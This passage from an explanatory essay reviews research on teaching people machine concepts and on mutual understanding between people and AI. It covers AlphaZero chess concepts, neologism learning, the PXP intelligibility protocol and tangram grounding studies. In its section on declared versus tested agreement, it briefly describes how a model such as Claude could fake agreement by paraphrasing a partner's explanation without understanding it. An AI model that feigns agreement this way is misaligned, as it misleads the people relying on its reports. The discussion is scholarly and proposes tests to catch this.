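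The researchers conclude that the grandmaster didn't learn this concept and may have needed more examples. They suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does. This is partly sensible, because human players get tired, have limited time and face opponents who make mistakes. A safe, simple position may be worth more to them than a slightly better but complicated one. A grandmaster could therefore understand AlphaZero's plan and still have good reasons not to adopt it.

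It is also unclear how new these concepts are. Provoking a pawn advance with a bishop is an old idea, and the grandmasters discussed AlphaZero's lines in ordinary chess vocabulary. When the researchers linked the discovered concepts to labelled ones, the first was associated with space and recapturing pieces, and the second was associated positively with active rooks and negatively with king safety. This suggests that AlphaZero was combining and weighing familiar concepts in new ways, which Schut and colleagues count as "super-human knowledge" because their definition includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Such combinations are probably easier to teach than a concept that isn't built from human ones.

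### Learning from a model and learning about it

A grandmaster could score better by adopting AlphaZero's idea or by getting better at predicting its moves. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) draw a similar distinction between learning *from* an AI system, which means improving one's own independent decisions, and learning *about* it, which means getting better at deciding how much weight to give its advice.

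Suppose a house is worth $350,000. Someone guesses $300,000, sees that a model predicts $340,000, and settles on $310,000. They have moved a quarter of the way towards the model. They could improve in two ways:

| | Own guess | Share of the way moved towards the model | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $300,000 | 25% | $310,000 |
| After learning from the model | $330,000 | 25% | $332,500 |
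| After learning about the model | $300,000 | 80% | $332,000 |

The final answers in the last two rows are nearly the same, but only the person who learned from the model would do better when working without it.

In a laboratory experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 288 people predicted house prices with the help of machine-learning models. Some models showed their decision rules, either simple or more complex, and others were black boxes. People who could see the rules, especially simple ones, learned more from the model and later made better predictions on their own. But people who worked with black boxes or more complex visible rules got better at weighting the model's advice, because they were less likely to discount it when they shouldn't have.

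The best design for the joint decision depended on how good the person was at the task initially. Weaker people benefited most from visible rules of moderate complexity, while skilled people did best with a black box because they had less to learn from the model and were more likely to ignore good advice. One possible reason is that people who can read a simple rule notice what it leaves out and become too confident that they can improve on it.

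The result with black boxes shows that a person can learn to rely on a model the right amount without learning any of its concepts. Measuring only the accuracy of their joint decisions therefore can't show whether they share an understanding. The chess study scored players on their agreement with AlphaZero. Testing them on positions where several strong programs agreed on the best move would have helped to show whether their own chess had improved.

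### Learning from machine-made rules

Experiments on rules avoid some of the chess study's problems because they compare people who receive help with people who learn alone. In the 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, described in the first section, students did much better after seeing the machine's rules. In the later trial with electrical circuits, explanations made no significant difference. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives details of the later trial that help explain why the results differed.

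Their learning program built its strategy in five steps, inventing a concept at each step and using it in the next. The first concept related two gates in a circuit if power from one could reach the light bulb only through the other. The second separated the gates that a test at a given point would check from the rest. The program used the remaining concepts to measure the two groups, compare different divisions and choose the test that divided the gates most evenly.

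The researchers scored people's choices by how much information a test would provide. If a fraction p of the possible faults is in the smaller group, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If any one of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits. Participants chose between tests like these in five questions for each of three domains, and the researchers scaled the scores so that the best available test in each question earned 1 point.

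Language models wrote explanations of this strategy that had to be clear to people without technical training, and other language models rated them on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and detail. Human experts then checked the best-rated explanations and chose one that described the strategy correctly. The ratings were unreliable even as a guide to correctness. For one of the three lessons, some of the other highly rated explanations contained a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

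The explanations were accurate but didn't help the people who read them. Ai and colleagues suspect that they were too long and thorough. In their 2021 experiments with games, they found that an explanation becomes harmful when understanding it takes more mental work than solving the problem without it. The circuit trial gives this account some support. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given the experts' shorter explanations outscored those who learned alone by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046). However, a new trial would have to confirm this result, because the researchers found it by dividing the participants after the main analysis had shown no effect, and they also tried divisions by reading speed and difficulty.

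A rule seems most useful when people can't easily find it themselves but can follow it once they see it. Hardly any of the students who looked for the 2018 rule in the examples found it, so they had a lot to gain from being shown it. People choosing circuit tests could do reasonably well with common sense and feedback. The first filter in the chess study is meant to select the more useful kind of concept, but it tests concepts on an AI student whose difficulties may be quite different from a person's.

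The rule-teaching experiments had proper comparison groups but taught familiar ideas, such as "grandparent" and halving the possibilities. The chess study is more likely to have taught people something new, but it had no comparison group.

### Coining words for concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for AlphaZero's concepts. An alternative is to coin a new word, or *neologism*, for a concept that one side has and the other lacks. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add such words to a language model's vocabulary in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

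A language model stores an *embedding* for each word or word fragment it can read. This is a list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network. To create a neologism, the researchers add one new embedding and leave everything else in the model unchanged. They then proceed as follows:

1. They start the new embedding as a copy of the embedding for an existing word that has nothing to do with the concept.
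2. They collect ordinary questions and add a request that uses the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer."
3. They pair each question with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. They adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the response that shows the concept.

The training examples never define the word. Its meaning comes entirely from the responses that follow it, much as a child might learn what "gently" means from what adults do after someone says it.

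Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and seven simple concepts. Each word had 2,100 training examples. They measured success as the share of the gap that the word closed between the model's normal responses and the training examples:

(score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

For example, the model normally answered in about 43 sentences, while the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, its answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. Across the seven concepts, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

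### Asking a model what its new word means

The researchers then asked the model to describe its new words, although they had never trained it on descriptions. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma described responses that lacked complete or meaningful content and compared them to "a digital shrug". The researchers call this *self-verbalization*.

A model can invent a plausible description, so the researchers devised a *plug-in* test. They replace the new word in the request with the model's description and see whether the same behaviour follows. They tested a single word that the model had offered as a synonym and a longer description that a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The table shows how much of the gap each closed.

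| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions mostly worked well, but passing the test doesn't show that a description is accurate. The one for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, so it made the model even more wrong than the training examples did. It told the model to respond with things like a random word or a string of random characters. A judge can score such a response as wrong even if it is nothing like the mistakes in the training examples. The test only measures whether a description has a similar effect to the training examples on one score,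 and quite different instructions can have that effect.

It is also hard to tell how far the model was reporting on itself, because its answers to the questionnaire could display the concept as well as describe it. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description on the frequent "likes" in Gemma's answers. An outside observer could have written that description without relying on Gemma's self-knowledge.

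### Synonyms that only machines understand

Some of the synonyms surprised the researchers. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed little more than the ingredients. Requesting "a lack answer" also cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4, though nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they reliably change a model's behaviour in a way that seems unrelated to their meaning for people.

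The results for "lack" show that two models can treat a word alike in a way that people might not expect. But a simpler explanation for other examples may be that Gemma was partly describing the word each embedding started from. The researchers started the embedding for short answers as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". They started the embedding for flattery from "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched" and "unique". For short answers, "accurate" itself closed 27% of the gap, which suggests that asking for almost any terse-sounding kind of answer makes this model write less. Researchers would need to compare a machine-only synonym with randomly chosen words to identify it more confidently.

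They would also need to test people. The experiments rely on word counts, ratings by language models and the behaviour of other models, none of which can show whether a person has learned a concept. Even the claim that people wouldn't understand "lack" is the researchers' own judgment. Someone asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that it should leave a lot out.

People already understand most of the seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, so those can't test whether people can learn a machine-only concept. In a further experiment that comes closer, the researchers trained a word, "likely", for responses to which a Gemini model gave a higher probability than to a reference response. People can state this definition but presumably can't tell from reading two good responses which one Gemini would give a higher probability. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's responses met the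 definition, compared with 28% when the request included five examples. Gemma could also combine the word with others, for instance when asked for a response that was short, likely and full of numbers. Researchers could test whether people can learn "likely" by giving them the same examples, or the model's description of the word, and asking them to pick the likelier of two new responses.

### Which representations a model can put into words

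Self-description works only for concepts that a model can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies which parts of its activations a model can report. Most of the paper's experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They look for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations in layer ℓ when the model processes word t. They calculate how a tiny change in h(ℓ, t) would affect the final layer at that word and at every later one, and average the result over many words in 1,000 texts:

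J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

To get a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, the researchers multiply a layer's activations by J(ℓ), then apply the step that normally turns the model's final activations into word scores. The averaging in J(ℓ) separates a general readiness to mention something from the effects of one particular sentence. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list in several layers, although the model didn't write it.

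They then tested whether this part of the activations controls what the model reports. They extracted a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another by changing one part of the vector at a time.

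| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 59% |
| Everything else | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on later layers turning the concept back into word directions. When the researchers prevented that, the effect disappeared.

A model can also use information without having a word for it ready. In one test, a model correctly predicted an adjective where the grammar of a passage required one, but the word "adjective" wasn't among its top candidates while it read the passage. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. Similarly, people can speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

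The method is limited in finding machine-only concepts because it finds one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, which comes from human text. A concept that people have no word for could show up only as a mixture of existing words, as may have happened when "lack" appeared for single-sentence answers. The concept might also lie mostly outside the reportable part. But not everything outside that part is a machine-only concept. When researchers split the vector for soccer, the leftover part presumably still concerns soccer, along with things like grammar and position in the text.

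If the descriptions of neologisms depend on the same reportable part, a model could respond correctly to a new word and still describe it badly. The word for using "like" may be an example, since it closed 103% of the gap while its description closed only 32%. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, and the two studies used different models. Teaching by example doesn't have this problem. The researchers could choose positions that illustrated AlphaZero's concepts even though AlphaZero has no words.

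### Whether existing words are enough

People often learn new things without new words, by combining ideas they already have into a longer description, so many would object that new words are unnecessary and researchers could simply translate a model's concepts into ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues reply in their earlier position paper that such a description may exist for any concept, but could be long and awkward to use. Someone who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would find conversation difficult, and couldn't form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

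This reply is a better argument that new words are convenient than that they are necessary. The later results also partly support the objection, because ordinary English descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words. But most of those concepts were familiar ones, which are bound to have good English descriptions. The grandmasters' experience is mixed evidence too. They could discuss AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess terms, but only after seeing the moves, and nobody tested whether a written description would have taught them as much.

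New words also discourage people from assuming too much. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the machine's version *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A label such as *snow*ₘ for the husky classifier's rule would remind people that the rule also responds to light backgrounds.

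The position paper acknowledges that people can't learn a concept from its name alone. It borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when something is just beyond what they can do alone but within what they can do with help. That is why the chess researchers chose world-class players. A beginner who saw AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would have had little chance of learning why it worked.

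In *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that researchers should give more attention to the person receiving an explanation. On this view, a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, but work on the inner mechanisms of networks has concentrated on faithfulness. Ayonrinde proposes *concept enrichment*, using a model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts. One version, *Pre-Explanation Learning*, would teach the concepts before giving the explanation. The other, *Mechanistic Socratic Explanation*, is named after Socrates' method of teaching through dialogue.

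Concept enrichment makes most sense when people will use the concept many times. A radiologist might reasonably spend a week learning to see a pattern that a model uses in thousands of scans, but a patient who wants to understand one diagnosis could not. Enrichment also carries a risk that a plain explanation doesn't, because a radiologist who learns a shortcut like the snow rule from a model may start making the model's mistakes even when working without it.

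## Exchanges in which both sides can object and revise

In the chess study, the teaching went only one way. When a grandmaster rejected one of AlphaZero's moves, the program could not receive the objection, answer it or reconsider the move. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) finds the same one-sidedness in Michie's grades of machine learning. Michie described a "human window", the range of messages that a human brain can take in, but no matching window for machines. The paper's protocol, PXP ("predict and explain"), lets each side object to the other's explanation and change its own.

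### How the tags work

A PXP agent can predict an answer for a case, explain its answer and learn from messages. It can also test whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. One agent opens a session with a message tagged INIT, and the agents then take turns. Each message contains a tag and the sender's current prediction and explanation. Either agent can end the session by sending TERM.

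To choose a tag, an agent compares the message it has received with its own prediction and explanation.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Predictions differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

Where the table gives two options, the agent first tries to learn from the message. It sends REVISE only if its updated prediction and explanation both match its partner's, and otherwise sends REFUTE. So a doctor who comes to accept part of a model's explanation still sends REFUTE if the two explanations don't agree.

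Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility entirely by these tags:

- A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is *two-way intelligible* if this is true of both agents.
- A machine-learning system is *strongly intelligible* for a person if every session between them is one-way intelligible for the person.
- It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if, in addition, the person sends REVISE in at least one session.

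The last two definitions are named after Michie's grades but require less. Michie's top grade requires people to perform better at a task after the machine has taught them, whereas a person can send REVISE without getting any better at it.

Refuting alone doesn't count as a sign of understanding. If someone receives a mathematical proof, sends a REFUTE tag and ends the session, the tag doesn't show whether they found a flaw in the proof or couldn't follow it.

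### A session about a wolf

Suppose an engineer adds a text generator to the husky classifier so that it can output reasons for its labels. A person and the classifier exchange messages about a photograph of a wolf on snow, and the engineer has set the classifier to retrain between messages.

1. **INIT.** The classifier opens with the prediction "wolf" and gives snow as the reason.
2. **REFUTE.** The person also thinks it is a wolf, but because of its snout and ears. The predictions match, the explanations don't, and the person isn't willing to adopt the snow rule.
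3. **REVISE.** The classifier retrains. It still predicts "wolf" but now gives the snout and ears as its reason, so it matches the person on both counts.
4. **RATIFY.** The person compares the two again and finds that everything matches.
5. **TERM.** The person ends the session.

Each side has ratified or revised once and neither has rejected, so the session is two-way intelligible. Baskar and colleagues call a machine that behaves like this a "compliant machine" and treat longer sessions of the same kind as examples of a person teaching a machine.

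If they discussed a husky on snow instead, the classifier would predict "wolf" because of the snow, and the person would answer "husky" because of the snout and ears. Neither the predictions nor the explanations match, so the person has to send REJECT, and the session counts as unintelligible for both sides. The classifier may still learn from the person's message after the session ends. But the protocol records the session as a failure even though this photograph reveals the snow rule, which the wolf on snow could not do.

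### What the proofs cover

Two agents are *compatible* if they always give the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Without compatibility, a session could loop forever. Baskar and colleagues prove that, when the agents are compatible, the partner can only ratify or end the session after a RATIFY or REVISE tag, and can only reject or end it after a REJECT tag.

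Compatible agents could still ratify, refute or reject each other endlessly. A modified protocol, PXP(k), allows at most k repetitions of each response, counting refutations of the prediction separately from refutations of the explanation. Every session therefore ends, and the longest possible one has 3k + 5 messages, including INIT and TERM.

PXP(k) guarantees that the agents stop, but they may stop because they have refuted each other as often as the rules allow. This guarantee is much weaker than Aaronson's bound on how many messages two rational agents need to roughly agree.

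Compatibility is also a large assumption. Before they begin, the two sides must share a standard for whether explanations agree, which is part of what they would hope to establish by talking. Baskar and colleagues suggest that agents could settle this in a preliminary exchange, but don't describe one. They expect that deciding whether two explanations in ordinary language agree may itself require a trained model.

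These rules also imply that a two-way intelligible session between compatible agents always ends with both sides declaring the same answer and the same explanation. The definition therefore excludes agents who understand each other and still disagree. The students who worked out that the husky classifier relied on snow understood its explanation, but under PXP they would have refuted it for as long as the session lasted.

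Baskar and colleagues discuss a case from an earlier study in which a senior radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 X-rays of possible Covid patients. Translated into tags, the assessments come to 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, so only 17 of the 30 sessions are one-way intelligible for the radiologist. But the radiologist added a clarification to each of the 11 refutations. One pointed out that the explanation didn't mention an opaque area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist could hardly have made that objection without understanding the explanation.

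Baskar and colleagues also list six informal axioms. Under these, an explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. They prove that whenever the tags make a session intelligible for one side, at least one of these axioms applies. For REVISE, though, the proof assumes that an agent has improved if its new answer and explanation match its partner's. A person who adopted the classifier's snow rule, for example, would send REVISE but get worse at recognising wolves.

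### Claude, a database and two chemists

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, tests PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, diagnosing X-rays and planning how to synthesise molecules. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of protocols for AI agents, each side wrote its messages to a shared database instead of sending them directly to the other, and a scheduler called on them in turn. A second language model judged whether the two sides' explanations agreed.

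Each condition had 20 sessions. In the experiments, a single session could be called "ultra-strong" for the machine if Claude revised, or for the human if the human did.

| Result | Share of sessions | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 85–95% | 17–19 |
| Ultra-strong for the machine | 40–75% | 8–15 |
| Ultra-strong for the human | 0% | 0 |

The X-ray sessions could not have shown a person learning from the model, because the "human" was a fixed database of diagnoses and reports. It could ratify, refute or reject what Claude sent, but it had no way to revise. So although the last row seems to show that people teach the model but never learn from it, these sessions provide no evidence about whether a radiologist would have learned anything from Claude.

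The database also changes the meaning of the first row, because it couldn't revise and so could satisfy the definition only by ratifying. A session about an X-ray therefore counts as two-way intelligible when Claude's diagnosis and explanation matched the stored ones, either at the start or after Claude changed them. This usefully measures whether Claude can reach a known answer with some feedback, but it has little to do with whether a person understands Claude.

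The lack of revisions is more informative for the free sessions with real chemists, who could have revised, but only two chemists took part. Both may have known the chemistry too well to need Claude's help, or been reluctant to back down, and more sessions with the same two people wouldn't show which explanation is right. Even 20 independent sessions without a revision would be consistent with people revising in about one session in seven. A chemist who picked up one useful idea but kept their own plan also would not have sent REVISE, so the tag misses smaller changes.

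A fairer test would pair Claude with people who could learn from it, such as chemistry students working on problems where Claude's plans are better than theirs. Experts can probably also learn from a machine that clearly outperforms them, as grandmasters did by studying AlphaZero's lines.

Later surveys describe these results more confidently than the evidence warrants. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) calls PXP "experimentally validated" in both domains, and *Beyond Message Passing* describes it as a way to "capture and measure the degree of mutual understanding". Both rely on the same 2024 work by the protocol's developers. Newer models are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may be out of date. A stronger model might give people more reason to revise, or it might just be better at writing explanations that its partner will ratify.

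### Declared agreement and tested agreement

The tags record *declared* agreement, in which each side, or a judge on their behalf, announces that their explanations match. Two sides have *tested* agreement if, working separately, they apply an explanation to new cases in the same way. Shared understanding requires tested agreement. In the wolf session, the tags would be the same whether the classifier had retrained on snouts and ears or still relied on snow and had changed only the reason it prints. Testing it on a photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish the two cases.

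Language models can easily reach declared agreement without tested agreement. In PXP, a refutation includes the sender's own answer and explanation. A model that receives one can paraphrase it to produce a matching message, whether or not it could use the explanation on another X-ray. So the 8 to 15 sessions in which Claude revised could include some where it learned something, some where it recognised a mistake it already knew enough to avoid, and some where it just went along with its partner.

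The judge can also add false agreement. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in ten pairs of explanations that disagree. If the explanations disagree in all five rounds of a session and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly accepts at least one pair is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The true error rate could be much lower. Researchers could estimate it by having people who don't know the judge's verdicts compare a sample of the same explanations.

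Researchers could test agreement directly by giving both sides new cases after the session, chosen so that their initial explanations and the one they settled on imply different answers. Each side would answer without seeing the other's response. The same kind of test before the session would measure how far they already agreed. Another group could receive the final explanation without any discussion. If that group did equally well, the exchange would have produced a good explanation, but taking part would have added no further benefit.

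Researchers could also test for compliance by having the human side defend a wrong answer. For the X-rays, they could have the database refute some correct diagnoses with plausible but false reports. If Claude revised nearly as often for the false reports as for the true ones, its revisions would be very weak evidence of understanding. If it refuted most of the false reports and gave good reasons, its agreement with the true ones would be stronger evidence.

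For a language model, the researchers would have to decide what counts as learning. The formal protocol assumes that an agent updates its hypothesis when it learns. But an ordinary conversation doesn't change a language model's weights, so anything Claude learned about one X-ray would be lost in a new conversation unless the software supplied the earlier exchange again. Testing Claude in the same conversation would show whether it can apply the explanation while it is still in context, while testing it in a new one would show whether the system as a whole retains the explanation.

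Passing such a test would establish shared understanding but not mutual understanding. To test for mutual understanding, researchers could also ask each side to predict the other's answers to the new cases and say how confident it is.

Some of the older examples that Baskar and colleagues discuss come closer to tested agreement than the experiments with Claude do. In one study, researchers gave chemists' background knowledge, written as logical statements, to two kinds of neural network that predicted the activity of molecules. With this knowledge, one kind predicted better on 71 of 73 datasets and the other on 63. These improvements are evidence that the networks could use the knowledge, but not that they used it as a chemist would.

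The other example is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that helped a pathologist interpret laboratory reports. It explained each conclusion by listing the rules that produced it. When the pathologist disagreed and supplied a correction, the system added or changed a rule. Over about 120 working days, it grew from about 200 rules to 950, and it gave the right conclusion for the right reasons about 92% of the time. A commercial successor was still interpreting about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

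Because PEIRS interpreted about 500 reports a day, each correction soon applied to patients the pathologist hadn't had in mind. Its explanations were also faithful, because they listed the rules that had produced the conclusion. Language models don't automatically have either advantage. But even with PEIRS, a person was teaching a machine, and the pathologist gained no new concepts from it.

### Finding where two interpretations differ

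A REFUTE tag shows that two sides disagree about a prediction or an explanation, but not which part of the explanation is at fault. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) offers a more detailed vocabulary. In its main example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text, which would also fit the request.

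They call each side's interpretation a *frame*. It contains the attributes that side considers relevant, their preferred values and how they depend on one another, and any constraints, aims and priorities. A frame belongs to a particular task, so the same designer might have a different frame for "appealing" when working on a company report. The frame also reflects a broader idea of what kind of thing the poster is. Two frames can differ in any of these parts, and each difference requires a different repair, or *move*.

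| What differs | In the poster example | A possible move |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Only the person has thought about the amount of text | Add the amount of text to the frame |
| Values | Both care about lettering but want different styles | Show two styles and ask which is closer |
| Constraints | Only the person knows the school's rules on contrast | State the minimum contrast |
| Priorities | The system puts novelty ahead of readability | Rank readability first |
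| Broader idea | The system has a birthday invitation in mind | Compare the poster to one in a children's museum |

Subramonyam and colleagues trace such mismatches to several causes. The two sides may have different information, goals or past experience. Even with the same information, they may notice different parts of it, recall different examples or imagine different situations. A short request also leaves out much of what the speaker has in mind, so the listener has to infer the rest.

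Moves can therefore address the causes as well as the frame itself. Telling the system that children will see the poster from across a school hallway gives it new information. Asking it to imagine a child looking from that distance prompts it to infer that the letters should be larger. Someone who knows only that the poster feels wrong might begin by asking for alternatives, because a vague correction such as "make it less childish" could change the colours they liked and leave the text unchanged. Once they find the mismatch, they can correct it directly.

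This is more helpful than a bare REFUTE, but PXP defines success more precisely. An alignment game succeeds when the remaining differences don't matter for the task, and Subramonyam and colleagues don't give a way to measure that.

Subramonyam and colleagues also offer no experimental evidence that the moves work. They developed the framework through more than 200 hours of discussion and by comparing it with problems reported in earlier systems, then reinterpreted three of those problems in detail. In one, teachers used an AI system to write quiz questions from a textbook, and some were poor because the system had trouble identifying what to focus on. They suggest that the system could display its frame for "important". A teacher might then remove an attribute such as how often a name appears, and give more weight to causes and effects. No teacher tried this in the study, and they acknowledge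 that the mismatch they infer may not have caused the poor questions. An experiment would have to compare the moves with what people already do, which is to rewrite the request and try again.

A displayed frame has the same problem as declared agreement, because a system could list "little text" in its frame and still produce a crowded poster. Subramonyam and colleagues state that an AI system's frame is a working description for people to inspect and edit, not a faithful account of what happens inside the model. Furby and colleagues found a related problem in concept bottleneck models, where most of the doctors' corrections to the concepts did not change the diagnosis. Researchers could test a frame by counterfactual simulation, changing one entry at a time.

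Agreement need only be good enough for the task, which also helps in choosing test cases. If a park uses the husky classifier to count wolves all year, the person and the classifier must agree about wolves on grass, but they needn't agree about cartoon wolves, which the park's cameras will never photograph.

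## Common ground in conversation between people and models

People settle what they mean in ordinary conversation without tags or displayed frames. *Common ground* is what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and accept, and *grounding* is the process of adding to it. In the 1980s, the psychologist Herbert Clark and his collaborators worked out how people do this, and researchers now use the same methods to test language models.

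### Presenting and accepting

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides each contribution to a conversation into a *presentation* phase, in which one person says something for the other to consider, and an *acceptance* phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On this account, he hasn't succeeded in asking his question until she starts to answer it, because only then can both of them believe that she understood.

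Partners in a conversation move on once they both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this standard the *grounding criterion*. Someone taking down a book's identification number reads it back, while a nod may be enough for gossip.

This is a much lower standard than the common knowledge in Aumann's theorem. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could get past its first sentence. Clark and Brennan respond that some evidence of understanding needs no separate reply. A relevant answer shows how the listener took the question and also moves the conversation on. A listener can also give evidence of understanding without words, by paying steady attention.

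### Twelve tangrams

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on grounding. Eight pairs of students took part, and the two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen with the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

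One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater" and kept using that name.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and a simple "okay" | 18% | 84% |

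The pairs got only 2% of placements wrong, so the shorter descriptions worked.

Descriptions also got shorter *within* each round, by 4.6 words with each successive position in the first round but only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that if this happened only because the director had fewer figures left to rule out, descriptions would have shortened equally in every round. Sixth-round descriptions were only about eight words long, which left less room to cut, but the difference remains in proportion to length. The drop per position was about 11% of the average description in the first round and 5% in the sixth. By the end, the pairs seem to have relied on names they had already agreed on.

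They also cite Krauss and Weinheimer's finding that speakers shorten their descriptions only if their listeners can talk back. Later evidence on the listener's role is less clear. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a newer collection of 83 tangram games. In the first round, listeners who replied to the speaker made errors 20% of the time, and those who chose without replying made errors 23% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. But the listeners decided when to reply. If they did so mainly when a description was confusing, their replies may have helped a lot with the harder cases.

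Shared understanding also has to extend to new cases. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) tested this with 151 pairs of people, who described a set of tangrams before and after playing a game with different ones. It concluded that the conventions carried over, so pairs apparently learn a list of names and also something about how their partner sees such figures.

### Models as speakers and listeners

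In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) used a similar game to test five models that handle both text and pictures, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The players saw four similar pictures and described each one six times.

None of the models became a more efficient speaker on its own. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. When the researchers told the models to keep shortening their messages, the first three did so but kept bringing in new words. New words defeat the purpose of shortening, because a listener who has learned "the ice skater" must stop and work out whether "the one with raised arms" is the same figure. The three behaved like people only when the instructions also told them to reuse their earlier words and then stick to the shortest version.

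The models did better as listeners. Hua and Artzi gave GPT-4 descriptions from recorded games between people. When it received each description without the earlier ones, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, because people's shorthand means less to an outsider. When it had the whole history and the pictures kept the same labels throughout, it reached 100%. But it might have done this by matching words to labels without using the pictures. With the pictures reshuffled each time, its accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

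Those models are old, but somewhat newer ones had the same trouble. According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on tangram games. Pairs of people had improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds of these games, but pairs of models did not form conventions in a comparable way.

### Training models to form conventions

It may be possible to train models to shorten their repeated references. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something a second time in fewer words. They trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the shorter phrase for the second mention. They also trained the models to prefer the longer phrase for first mentions, so that they wouldn't use shorthand before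 a partner could follow it.

The test was a game that was not part of the training, in which a speaker describes household objects without naming them. Before training, the models' messages often got longer over the six rounds. After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Accuracy rose as the messages shortened, but they were still longer than people's messages, which ended at about 17 characters.

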